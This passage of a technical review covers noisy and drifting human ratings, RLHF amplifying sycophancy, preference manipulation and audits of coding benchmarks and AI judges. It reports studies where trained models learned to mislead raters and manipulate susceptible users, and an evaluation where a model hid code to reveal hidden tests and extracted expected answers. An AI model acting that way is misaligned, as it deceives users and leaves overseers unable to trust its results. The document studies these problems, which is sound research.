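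Ordinary training ignores when ratings were collected, so it treats drift as label noise, as Son and colleagues point out. If raters chose A 80% of the time in the first half of a project and 20% in the second half, the pooled labels split 50/50, just as they would if the raters had no opinion.

### How selection amplifies a small bias

These calculations concern what the reward model learns. A small bias in its scores can have a large effect on the trained model's behaviour once a developer optimises for them.

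The simplest example is best-of-N selection, where a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of the sampled answers flatter the user and the reward model always ranks those first. The selected answer is then flattering whenever at least one sample is, which happens 34% of the time with four samples ($1-0.9^4$) and 81% of the time with 16.

Reinforcement learning can make flattering answers dominant even when the bias toward them is less extreme. If raters prefer them 60/40, they score just 0.41 higher. When flattering answers start at 10% of the total, their share in the best possible model is 14% when $\beta$ is 1, 36% when $\beta$ is 0.25 and about 86% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

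Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result that covers both examples. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. In this report's notation, reinforcement learning changes the rate of agreement on a prompt by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathrm{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

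where the covariance and the average are taken over answers from the model before this stage. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule that depends on each answer's rank.

Optimisation amplifies a tendency the starting model already has, so the size of the change also depends on how often that model agrees with false beliefs. In the best-of-16 example, a starting model that agrees with them 0.1% of the time instead of 10% would end up doing so only 1.6% of the time.

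Shapira and colleagues trace the bias back to the raters using comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. They convert each win probability into a score gap and average the gaps. If agreeing answers score higher on average, they also receive a higher average reward, and weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic. A rater can produce this bias by preferring a supportive tone or by sharing the user's mistake.

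This part of the theory needs stronger assumptions than the covariance formula does. It assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. If their choices don't fit, the bias has to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit. Both parts assume that reinforcement learning finds the exact best model, which real training only approximates.

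Even under these assumptions, win rates alone don't predict whether training will make agreement more common. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so blatant that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than the correction's because the blatant ones score so badly. Very weak optimisation therefore makes agreement slightly rarer. At $\beta = 1$, agreement becomes more common instead, because training shifts probability from the blatant answers to the subtle ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen in either direction, so a developer who tests for sycophancy after light training can't assume that the result will hold after heavier training.

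To find out how common the bias is, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers and didn't control for length or emotional tone, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect style. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, which leaves no factual error to correct. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and companies may use much larger ones.

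Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistake. If they are right, users' thumbs-up votes are riskier than labels from independent raters. That would fit the 2025 ChatGPT update, which became sycophantic after OpenAI added such votes to training.

### When the system changes what people prefer

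The drift calculation assumes that preferences change independently of the model. But a chatbot that people use every day may change what they prefer. If it does, giving recent ratings more weight lets the system improve its score by making people easier to please.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, in which an AI system acts, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the extended model, the system's actions can also change the person's reward function.

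Carroll and colleagues' main example is a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses the system 100 points but turns him into someone who likes them, and every later one gains it 100 points. If each step is scored by his preferences at that time, the system comes out ahead from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, a system has an incentive to change a person's preferences whenever one irreversible change leads to a higher average reward than is possible without it.

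Making the system consider only the next step doesn't reliably prevent this. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces trust later, so a system that ignores later effects would choose it when a longer-sighted one wouldn't.

Carroll and colleagues use these toy examples to show that the failures are possible, not to estimate how often they occur. The examples also apply only loosely to ordinary RLHF, because a paid rater who judges a few answers has little time to develop new tastes. An answer can still influence the rating through flattery or by hiding a mistake. The problem applies more directly to products that learn from the same users over months.

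### Which version of a preference should count

Suppose a user chooses blunt feedback over praise 80% of the time in January. By June, after months with a chatbot, the same user chooses praise 80% of the time. A statistical model with dated labels can estimate both rates and test whether the June choices are more erratic. With a comparison group of people who didn't use the chatbot, it can also estimate how much of the change the chatbot caused. But these estimates don't determine whether the developer should train on the January preference or the June one, because both sets of choices may accurately reflect what the user wanted at the time.

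Carroll and colleagues keep the mathematics of Bob's case but replace the conspiracy theories with maths lessons that a pupil dislikes at first and later enjoys. The numbers are the same, but most people would welcome this change. Carroll and colleagues also assume throughout that the developer knows every reward function and exactly how each action changes it. The earlier and later person still disagree under that assumption, so better measurement can't remove the disagreement.

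The usual choice is to score the system by a person's latest preference. This respects people's right to change their minds, and they may have learned something in the meantime. Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important. Using the latest preference works well if the change came from outside the system. But if the system can influence the change, scoring it by the final preference gives it the strongest incentive to do so. The system is rewarded for converting Bob even over a single step, because only his opinion after the conversion counts.

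Using the earliest preference would protect Bob, but it would also trap people in views they might otherwise have outgrown. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he lost interest. Retraining on new ratings might not help, since he would repeat the preference the system had maintained. Using the earliest preference also doesn't prevent the system from influencing people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition turns him into someone permanently unhappy with the result.

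A third answer is to ask what people would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a person should be able to look back on the whole course of events and not reject it. They judge this by the person's final preferences, so the converted Bob may approve of his conversion, and the test on its own has the same weakness as using the latest preference.

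Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, and a rule against making factual errors worse. That rule would count against Bob's conversion if the theories were false, but it assumes that accuracy matters, which no pattern in his ratings could establish. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline or the size of the limits, and they acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone who is already addicted.

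The most cautious option is to give no version priority. Carroll and colleagues define a rule that lets a system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. The rule prevents harm by any version's standards, but it also rules out most useful actions when the versions disagree. In Bob's case, it permits only doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often lead to inaction in practice, and Carroll and colleagues accept that this is its main drawback.

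How much weight to give recent ratings matters little for most training data, because people's preference for working code or correct dates is unlikely to change much as they use a chatbot. It matters most for tone, emotional support and political content, where a chatbot could plausibly change what people like. Before giving recent ratings more weight in these areas, a developer would need to compare regular users with people who have had little contact with the system. If only the regular users' preferences have changed, treating that change as ordinary drift would reward the system for influencing them.

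## Training experiments that rely on ratings alone

To measure how far training on ratings goes wrong, researchers need to know how good each answer really is, and buying enough careful human judgments is very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of the labels. They could then optimise answers for a proxy's score and check the gold score at every step.

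Many later experiments copy this set-up. It lets researchers choose exactly how unreliable the labels are, but the simulated raters make only the kinds of mistakes that the researchers thought to include.

### Overoptimisation with a perfectly consistent rater

In the 2022 experiments, the gold model always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better, so the labels were stable. Overoptimisation still occurred, as the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

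Two short formulas describe the gold score. The researchers measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over its answers, a quantity known as the KL divergence. If $d$ is the square root of that distance, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. Halving $b$ doubles both the peak's height and the distance to it. The researchers chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with up to 60,000.

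Larger proxies and more labels both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times didn't. The penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

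Random error in the proxy can't easily explain why quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores always raises the expected gold score. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, the expected gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as consistently overrating one type of answer.

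The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,300 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. The exact shape is less certain, because with the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%).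 The paper also derives that the amount of optimisation the labels can support grows only with the logarithm of $M$. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model.

### How much damage noisy labels do

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the quality of the labels instead. They trained a small language model with DPO on summaries and on dialogue, using labels from an 11-billion-parameter gold model. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, then used the gold model's scores to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

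Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Theory predicts some steepening, because a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ leaves a fraction $1-2\varepsilon$ of the signal. Going from 10% to 20% flips reduces that fraction from 0.8 to 0.6, a loss of a quarter, while going from 35% to 45% reduces it from 0.3 to 0.1, a loss of two-thirds. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50% the trained model was worse than the starting model. Strengthening the drift penalty did not reverse the losses from noise and sometimes made them worse.

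The researchers compared flips spread evenly over all pairs, flips concentrated on close pairs, and labels from a gold model whose scores they had blurred. At the same overall flip rate, all three did similar harm. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping the labels on all of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This seems to contradict the first result, but a rater who is unsure about a close pair reverses it only some of the time, so the better answer keeps a majority. Swapping every close pair therefore models a shared bias in close calls better than it models hesitation.

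The same study also swapped labels at random. Swapping 16% of them halved the average score gap for a reward model with 86 million parameters, while halving it for one with 2 billion took 33%. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell little at first, by 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model with 10% swapped, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the narrowing gap. With 50% swapped, best-of-N selection did not improve the answers, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of samples grew. Its scores had also become more strongly correlated with length, so a reward model that has learned nothing about quality may still give long answers higher scores.

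Researchers in this area often say that 20–40% of real preference labels are noisy. Gao, Alon and Metzler take such figures from comparisons with a reference judgment. On MT-Bench, for example, 19–37% of crowd workers' choices differed from the reference. Some of those workers may have disagreed with the reference and would do so again if asked, so the figures can't be used directly as noise levels on the noise curve.

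### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, the training loss can compensate. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss $L$ with

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen over rejected}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected over chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss that clean labels would have given. With a flip rate of 15%, each label gets a weight of 1.21 in its recorded direction and −0.21 in the opposite direction. If A wins 71% of the recorded comparisons, its corrected win rate is 80%.

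The correction removes the bias but can't restore the information lost to flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. When 40% are flipped, the bound is five times as large as with clean labels, and offsetting that takes 25 times as many labels.

The method also needs the right flip rate. In the example above, assuming a rate of 5% recovers a win rate of only 73%, while assuming 25% gives 92%. Assuming 30% gives 102.5%, which is impossible for a probability. The loss then has no minimum, so training keeps pushing the two scores further apart. The developer can't determine the correct rate from the labels alone, because careful raters with a weaker preference would also produce a 71% win rate.

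Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer knows the flip rate. In practice, they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data. If every rater had a settled view, developers could estimate the rate by asking each question twice, since a 15% flip rate makes a rater's two answers differ 25.5% of the time. But if raters are torn between the answers, this method would count their hesitation as error.

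Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss designed to work even when the estimate is too high. They tested it against other methods on two public datasets, one of helpful dialogue and one of summaries, after flipping an extra 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-5 judged how often each trained model beat the same model before training. The results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were as follows.

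| Method | Dialogue, 0 / 20 / 40% extra flips | Summaries, 0 / 20 / 40% extra flips |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| IPO (squared loss, no flip correction) | 85.6 / 89.3 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 80.3 / 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Loss from Wang and colleagues | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

With 40% extra flips in the dialogue data, both corrected methods did about as well as plain DPO did with no extra flips, which is strong evidence for correcting for flips statistically. Their large advantage on summaries without extra flips is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute gains like this to noise already in the data, but IPO does equally well on the summaries without correcting for flips, so plain DPO may just be weak on that dataset.

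The researchers tuned every method's settings, so the table doesn't show the effect of a badly chosen flip rate, which they say can make robust DPO worse than plain DPO. Applying the same correction to reward models gave mixed results even after tuning. On UltraFeedback, a larger and more varied dataset, it lowered the win rate from 68.9% to 63.6% with one 8-billion-parameter model and raised it from 54.3% to 63.9% with another.

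The new loss tolerates overestimates of the flip rate because its derivation assumes that each pair has one right answer, which every rater would choose if they made no mistakes. If the true preference is 80/20 for A and A wins 71% of the recorded comparisons, assuming a flip rate of 29% or more raises the estimated preference for A to 100%. That may be harmless for a factual question, but for a question of taste it ignores the minority who consistently prefer B.

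### Discounting old labels

Robust DPO treats all labels the same regardless of age. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), from Son and colleagues, discounts older labels. It needs a date for each label and a suitable value of $\gamma$, the factor that shrinks a label's weight at each time step.

In one test, the researchers spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps. One reward model supplied the early labels, and a second with different preferences supplied the rest, starting at step 51, 66 or 81. With the latest switch, only 20% of the labels reflect current preferences, but at $\gamma = 0.95$ those labels carry about 65% of the weight. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy on current preferences even when the two reward models disagreed on every pair, while plain DPO mostly learned the old preferences. The two methods performed about equally well when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs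 or fewer. They also performed similarly when there was no drift, so discounting did little harm in that test.

Another test simulated gradual change by shifting survey answers from typical American responses towards typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, while the standard methods reached about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the language model could learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

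The discount $\gamma$ is this method's equivalent of the flip rate, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing how many months of labels to use. In a simple simulation, any value from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy, though lower values took longer to reach it. But preferences in that simulation had stopped changing for the last third of the period, so even a short memory contained plenty of up-to-date labels. In one of the language model experiments, the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, giving about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 at step 81. A developer with real ratings wouldn't know that date and might not know whether any switch had happened.

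### Approval without correctness

Neither fix helps when raters reliably approve of the wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can cause this. The researchers used standard RLHF to train models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

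The time limit matters, since people with an hour and a debugger would probably have caught more of the errors. But paid raters also work quickly, and *Aligning to Illusions* adds later evidence that they may not examine answers closely. The experimenter showed its 50 participants answers they had rejected as if they had chosen them, and they missed 91% of these 200 swaps. Some then praised details found only in the rejected answer. The 91% is not an error rate for ordinary labels, because the experimenter made the swaps.

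*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and colleagues, 2024) studied training on approval from users instead of paid raters. Language models played the users and gave feedback in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. The models in training learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hide most of the problem. Because some simulated users were designed to be easy to manipulate, the experiment can't show how common the behaviour would be with real people.

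### How much sycophancy is in the ratings

Both 2024 studies show what training can do with a flawed signal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined how large the flaw is in real human ratings. They used an AI grader on three datasets of human choices to score how far each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers 92% of the time.

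| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as with correct factual claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena dataset but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

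Training can amplify a weak preference in the data into a large effect, as Shapira and colleagues describe. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, and strong optimisation can make agreeable answers dominant from a preference of that size. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the human datasets without training models on them, so they didn't test how much amplification would follow. Their margins may also reflect something other than a taste for agreement, because the two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, and the better model may also be the more agreeable one.

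To look for other sources of sycophancy, the study then trained a small Llama model using rubrics that told an AI judge to reward qualities such as empathy and social harmony. This raised inappropriate agreement by 3 percentage points compared with rubrics that played those qualities down. However, the researchers had chosen qualities that seemed likely to cause problems. When qualities were chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

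Personalisation had the largest effect, without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Conversations with a different person also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. So a model can become more sycophantic in use even if the ratings used to train it don't change, and better rating data alone wouldn't prevent that.

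### Real raters and simulated ones

Most of these experiments simulated the instability they were studying.

| Work | Source of the ratings | Source of the instability |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Gold model | None |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Gold model | None, or simulated flips |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Gold model | Simulated flips |
| Son and colleagues | Reward models and survey data | Simulated drift |
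| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Users' built-in susceptibility |
| *Aligning to Illusions*, reward model tests | People | Swaps added to errors of unknown size |
| Wang and colleagues, dialogue and summaries | People | Flips added to errors of unknown size |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, preference data | People | Not measured |

Wen and colleagues had people judge the finished models and could check their verdicts against correct answers, but did not measure whether a person would give the same verdict twice. None of these studies trained a model on ratings from people whose response instability the researchers had measured. Evenly spread random flips also differ from the instability in the kidney study, which clustered on difficult items and particular people.

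### The case for modelling ratings better

Even so, the experiments support developers who would rather use ratings more carefully than add other signals. Training still works with a good deal of random noise, and corrected loss functions recover much of the performance lost to heavy noise. More labels and larger reward models delay overoptimisation. Community Alignment shows almost no overall preference for agreeable answers, which suggests that choosing raters and instructions well could remove some biases before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend rebalancing the data so that the pressure to agree doesn't fall mostly on claims that need correction.

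Better models of raters could improve on a single flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise argues that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, which fits the retest studies.

Raters can also judge how much better one answer is than another, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on these graded judgments. Systematic shifts in the training labels left accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Entirely random labels reduced it to 53.2%.

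All of these methods assume something about how raters make mistakes, and the labels can't fully confirm that assumption. This matters most when raters share a mistake, because a model of random error gives no basis for correcting labels that most raters agree on. Giving raters more time or better tools might help without adding another signal to training, but a developer would still need an independent way to tell whether the raters had become more accurate. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because their reading questions and programming problems had known answers.

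## Audits of automatic checks and AI judges

Unlike raters, a program that compares each answer with a known one doesn't get tired, and persuasive writing doesn't affect it. But it can reject correct answers (false negatives), accept wrong ones (false positives), and leave parts of a task, or whole kinds of task, unexamined (gaps in coverage). Recent audits found all of these problems in checks that developers rely on.

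### Correct answers that fail

Even in maths, which seems the easiest case, a program has to recognise the right answer in whatever form the model writes it. If the known answer is a list and the model gives the same numbers in a different order, a simple comparison will reject it. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to 250 maths problems.

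| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based program | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based program | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Maths reward model, lenient threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Maths reward model, strict threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rule-based programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but even the best one rejected nearly a third of the correct ones. With a lenient threshold, the reward model recognised more correct answers but also let many wrong ones through. With a strict threshold, it accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than the best program did. Half of the test problems were chosen because their answers have awkward formats, so false negatives should be less common in ordinary maths training.

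False negatives can stop a model from learning anything from a problem. A common training method has the model write several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and the strictest program recognises each correct one 10% of the time. About 65% of the time, all eight score zero, so no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing. In practice, the misses cluster on problems with unusual answer formats, so training favours problems that are easy to check, as Tao and colleagues point out.

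### Code that passes its tests

False positives are a bigger concern with code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix. Hidden unit tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed automatic tests. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. These four did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR concluded that they would reject roughly half of the passing changes, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

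To measure that noise, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, and the adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' scores on the automatic tests. This wasn't a true retest, because a different person may have approved the original change and the maintainers worked without their usual automated tools. Still, the result suggests that expert reviewers are also quite inconsistent.

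Some rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke other code, so they were strictly false positives. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests didn't check. The models had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

METR found little sign that the tests reject good changes. Maintainers also reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found such a false negative in only one. OpenAI found many more false negatives by examining the problems that models fail most often.

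*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a valid solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

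The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI left out the problems that o3 solved reliably, and tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so problems with such tests were more likely to be audited. If the 362 problems outside the audit had no faults, the overall share of faulty problems would be about 16%, still higher than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated earlier. The audit also provides little evidence about false positives, because models tend to pass problems with weak tests, and those problems were therefore more likely to be left out.

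Models can pass faulty tests by remembering the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details. A benchmark can therefore become easier as its solutions spread through training data, even if its tests don't change.

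OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later in 2026 it audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of all public tasks) as broken. In a separate review, five engineers were assigned to each flagged task, and 249 tasks (34.1%) were classed as broken. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

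This audit did look for false positives. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. So the number of errors an audit finds in an objective metric also depends on human judgment.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, but at most 72.6% were sound according to the agent-assisted review. Models must therefore have passed some broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

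OpenAI has an interest in attributing its models' failures to flawed tests. But it published examples from the first audit that outsiders can check, and it withdrew its own recommendation because of the second.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

Someone also has to decide what counts as a pass when a model exploits a flaw. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer.

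| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Treating cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure honest problem-solving, but it works only for cheating that METR detects. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

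The small number of long tasks makes this worse. METR (2026) says that 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or more. Only five are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few changed results can move the estimate a long way. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

A developer who uses test results as a reward has to decide whether each training attempt involved cheating. Training reinforces any cheating the developer doesn't detect.

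### AI judges that change their verdicts

An AI judge can assess answers that no program can check, but it may give a different verdict when run again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges, three times each, with identical prompts and settings. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where judges pick the better of two conversations or declare a tie, agreement was lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56.

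On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of cases. In the other cases, at most one of the three pairs of runs could agree, so two runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average. In the small retest of ChatGPT users, people repeated their preference 68% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but these figures aren't evidence that AI judges are much steadier than people. Haldar and Hockenmaier couldn't make this comparison because their benchmarks contain no repeated human ratings.

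Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Switching off the randomness makes verdicts repeatable, but it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat this as a real loss, although the drop was no larger than about one standard deviation between ordinary runs. The result does show that a repeatable verdict isn't necessarily more accurate.

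*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a much larger gap between consistency and accuracy. Two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a 100-point scale. They gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated with average human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340. The Llama judge also scored answers 23 points too high on average.

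The study is small, and the answers came from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. The nine human raters agreed with one another with an average correlation of 0.967. Few rating studies find agreement that close, so the work would be worth repeating with other raters.

### Position, length and citations

Some of a judge's errors consistently favour one kind of answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen judges on answers built from true and false statements. Some answers had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. When two answers were equally good, GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate one. It also always chose an answer with markdown formatting over one without. But judges penalised obvious padding, so the bias favours text that looks substantial rather than length alone.

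The researchers also estimated how much each judge favoured the first answer it saw. For Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, the effect was 1.08 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, enough to make it choose the first of two equally good answers about 75% of the time. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite favoured the second answer and would choose the first only about 21% of the time. As with human raters, showing each pair in both orders cancels this bias.

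The bias towards elaboration was strong in several cheap judges and absent in the most capable ones. But capable judges can have other biases. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed citations or source labels. Although the judges could declare a tie, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time. Added length alone did not produce the full effect.

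### Why correcting for length can backfire

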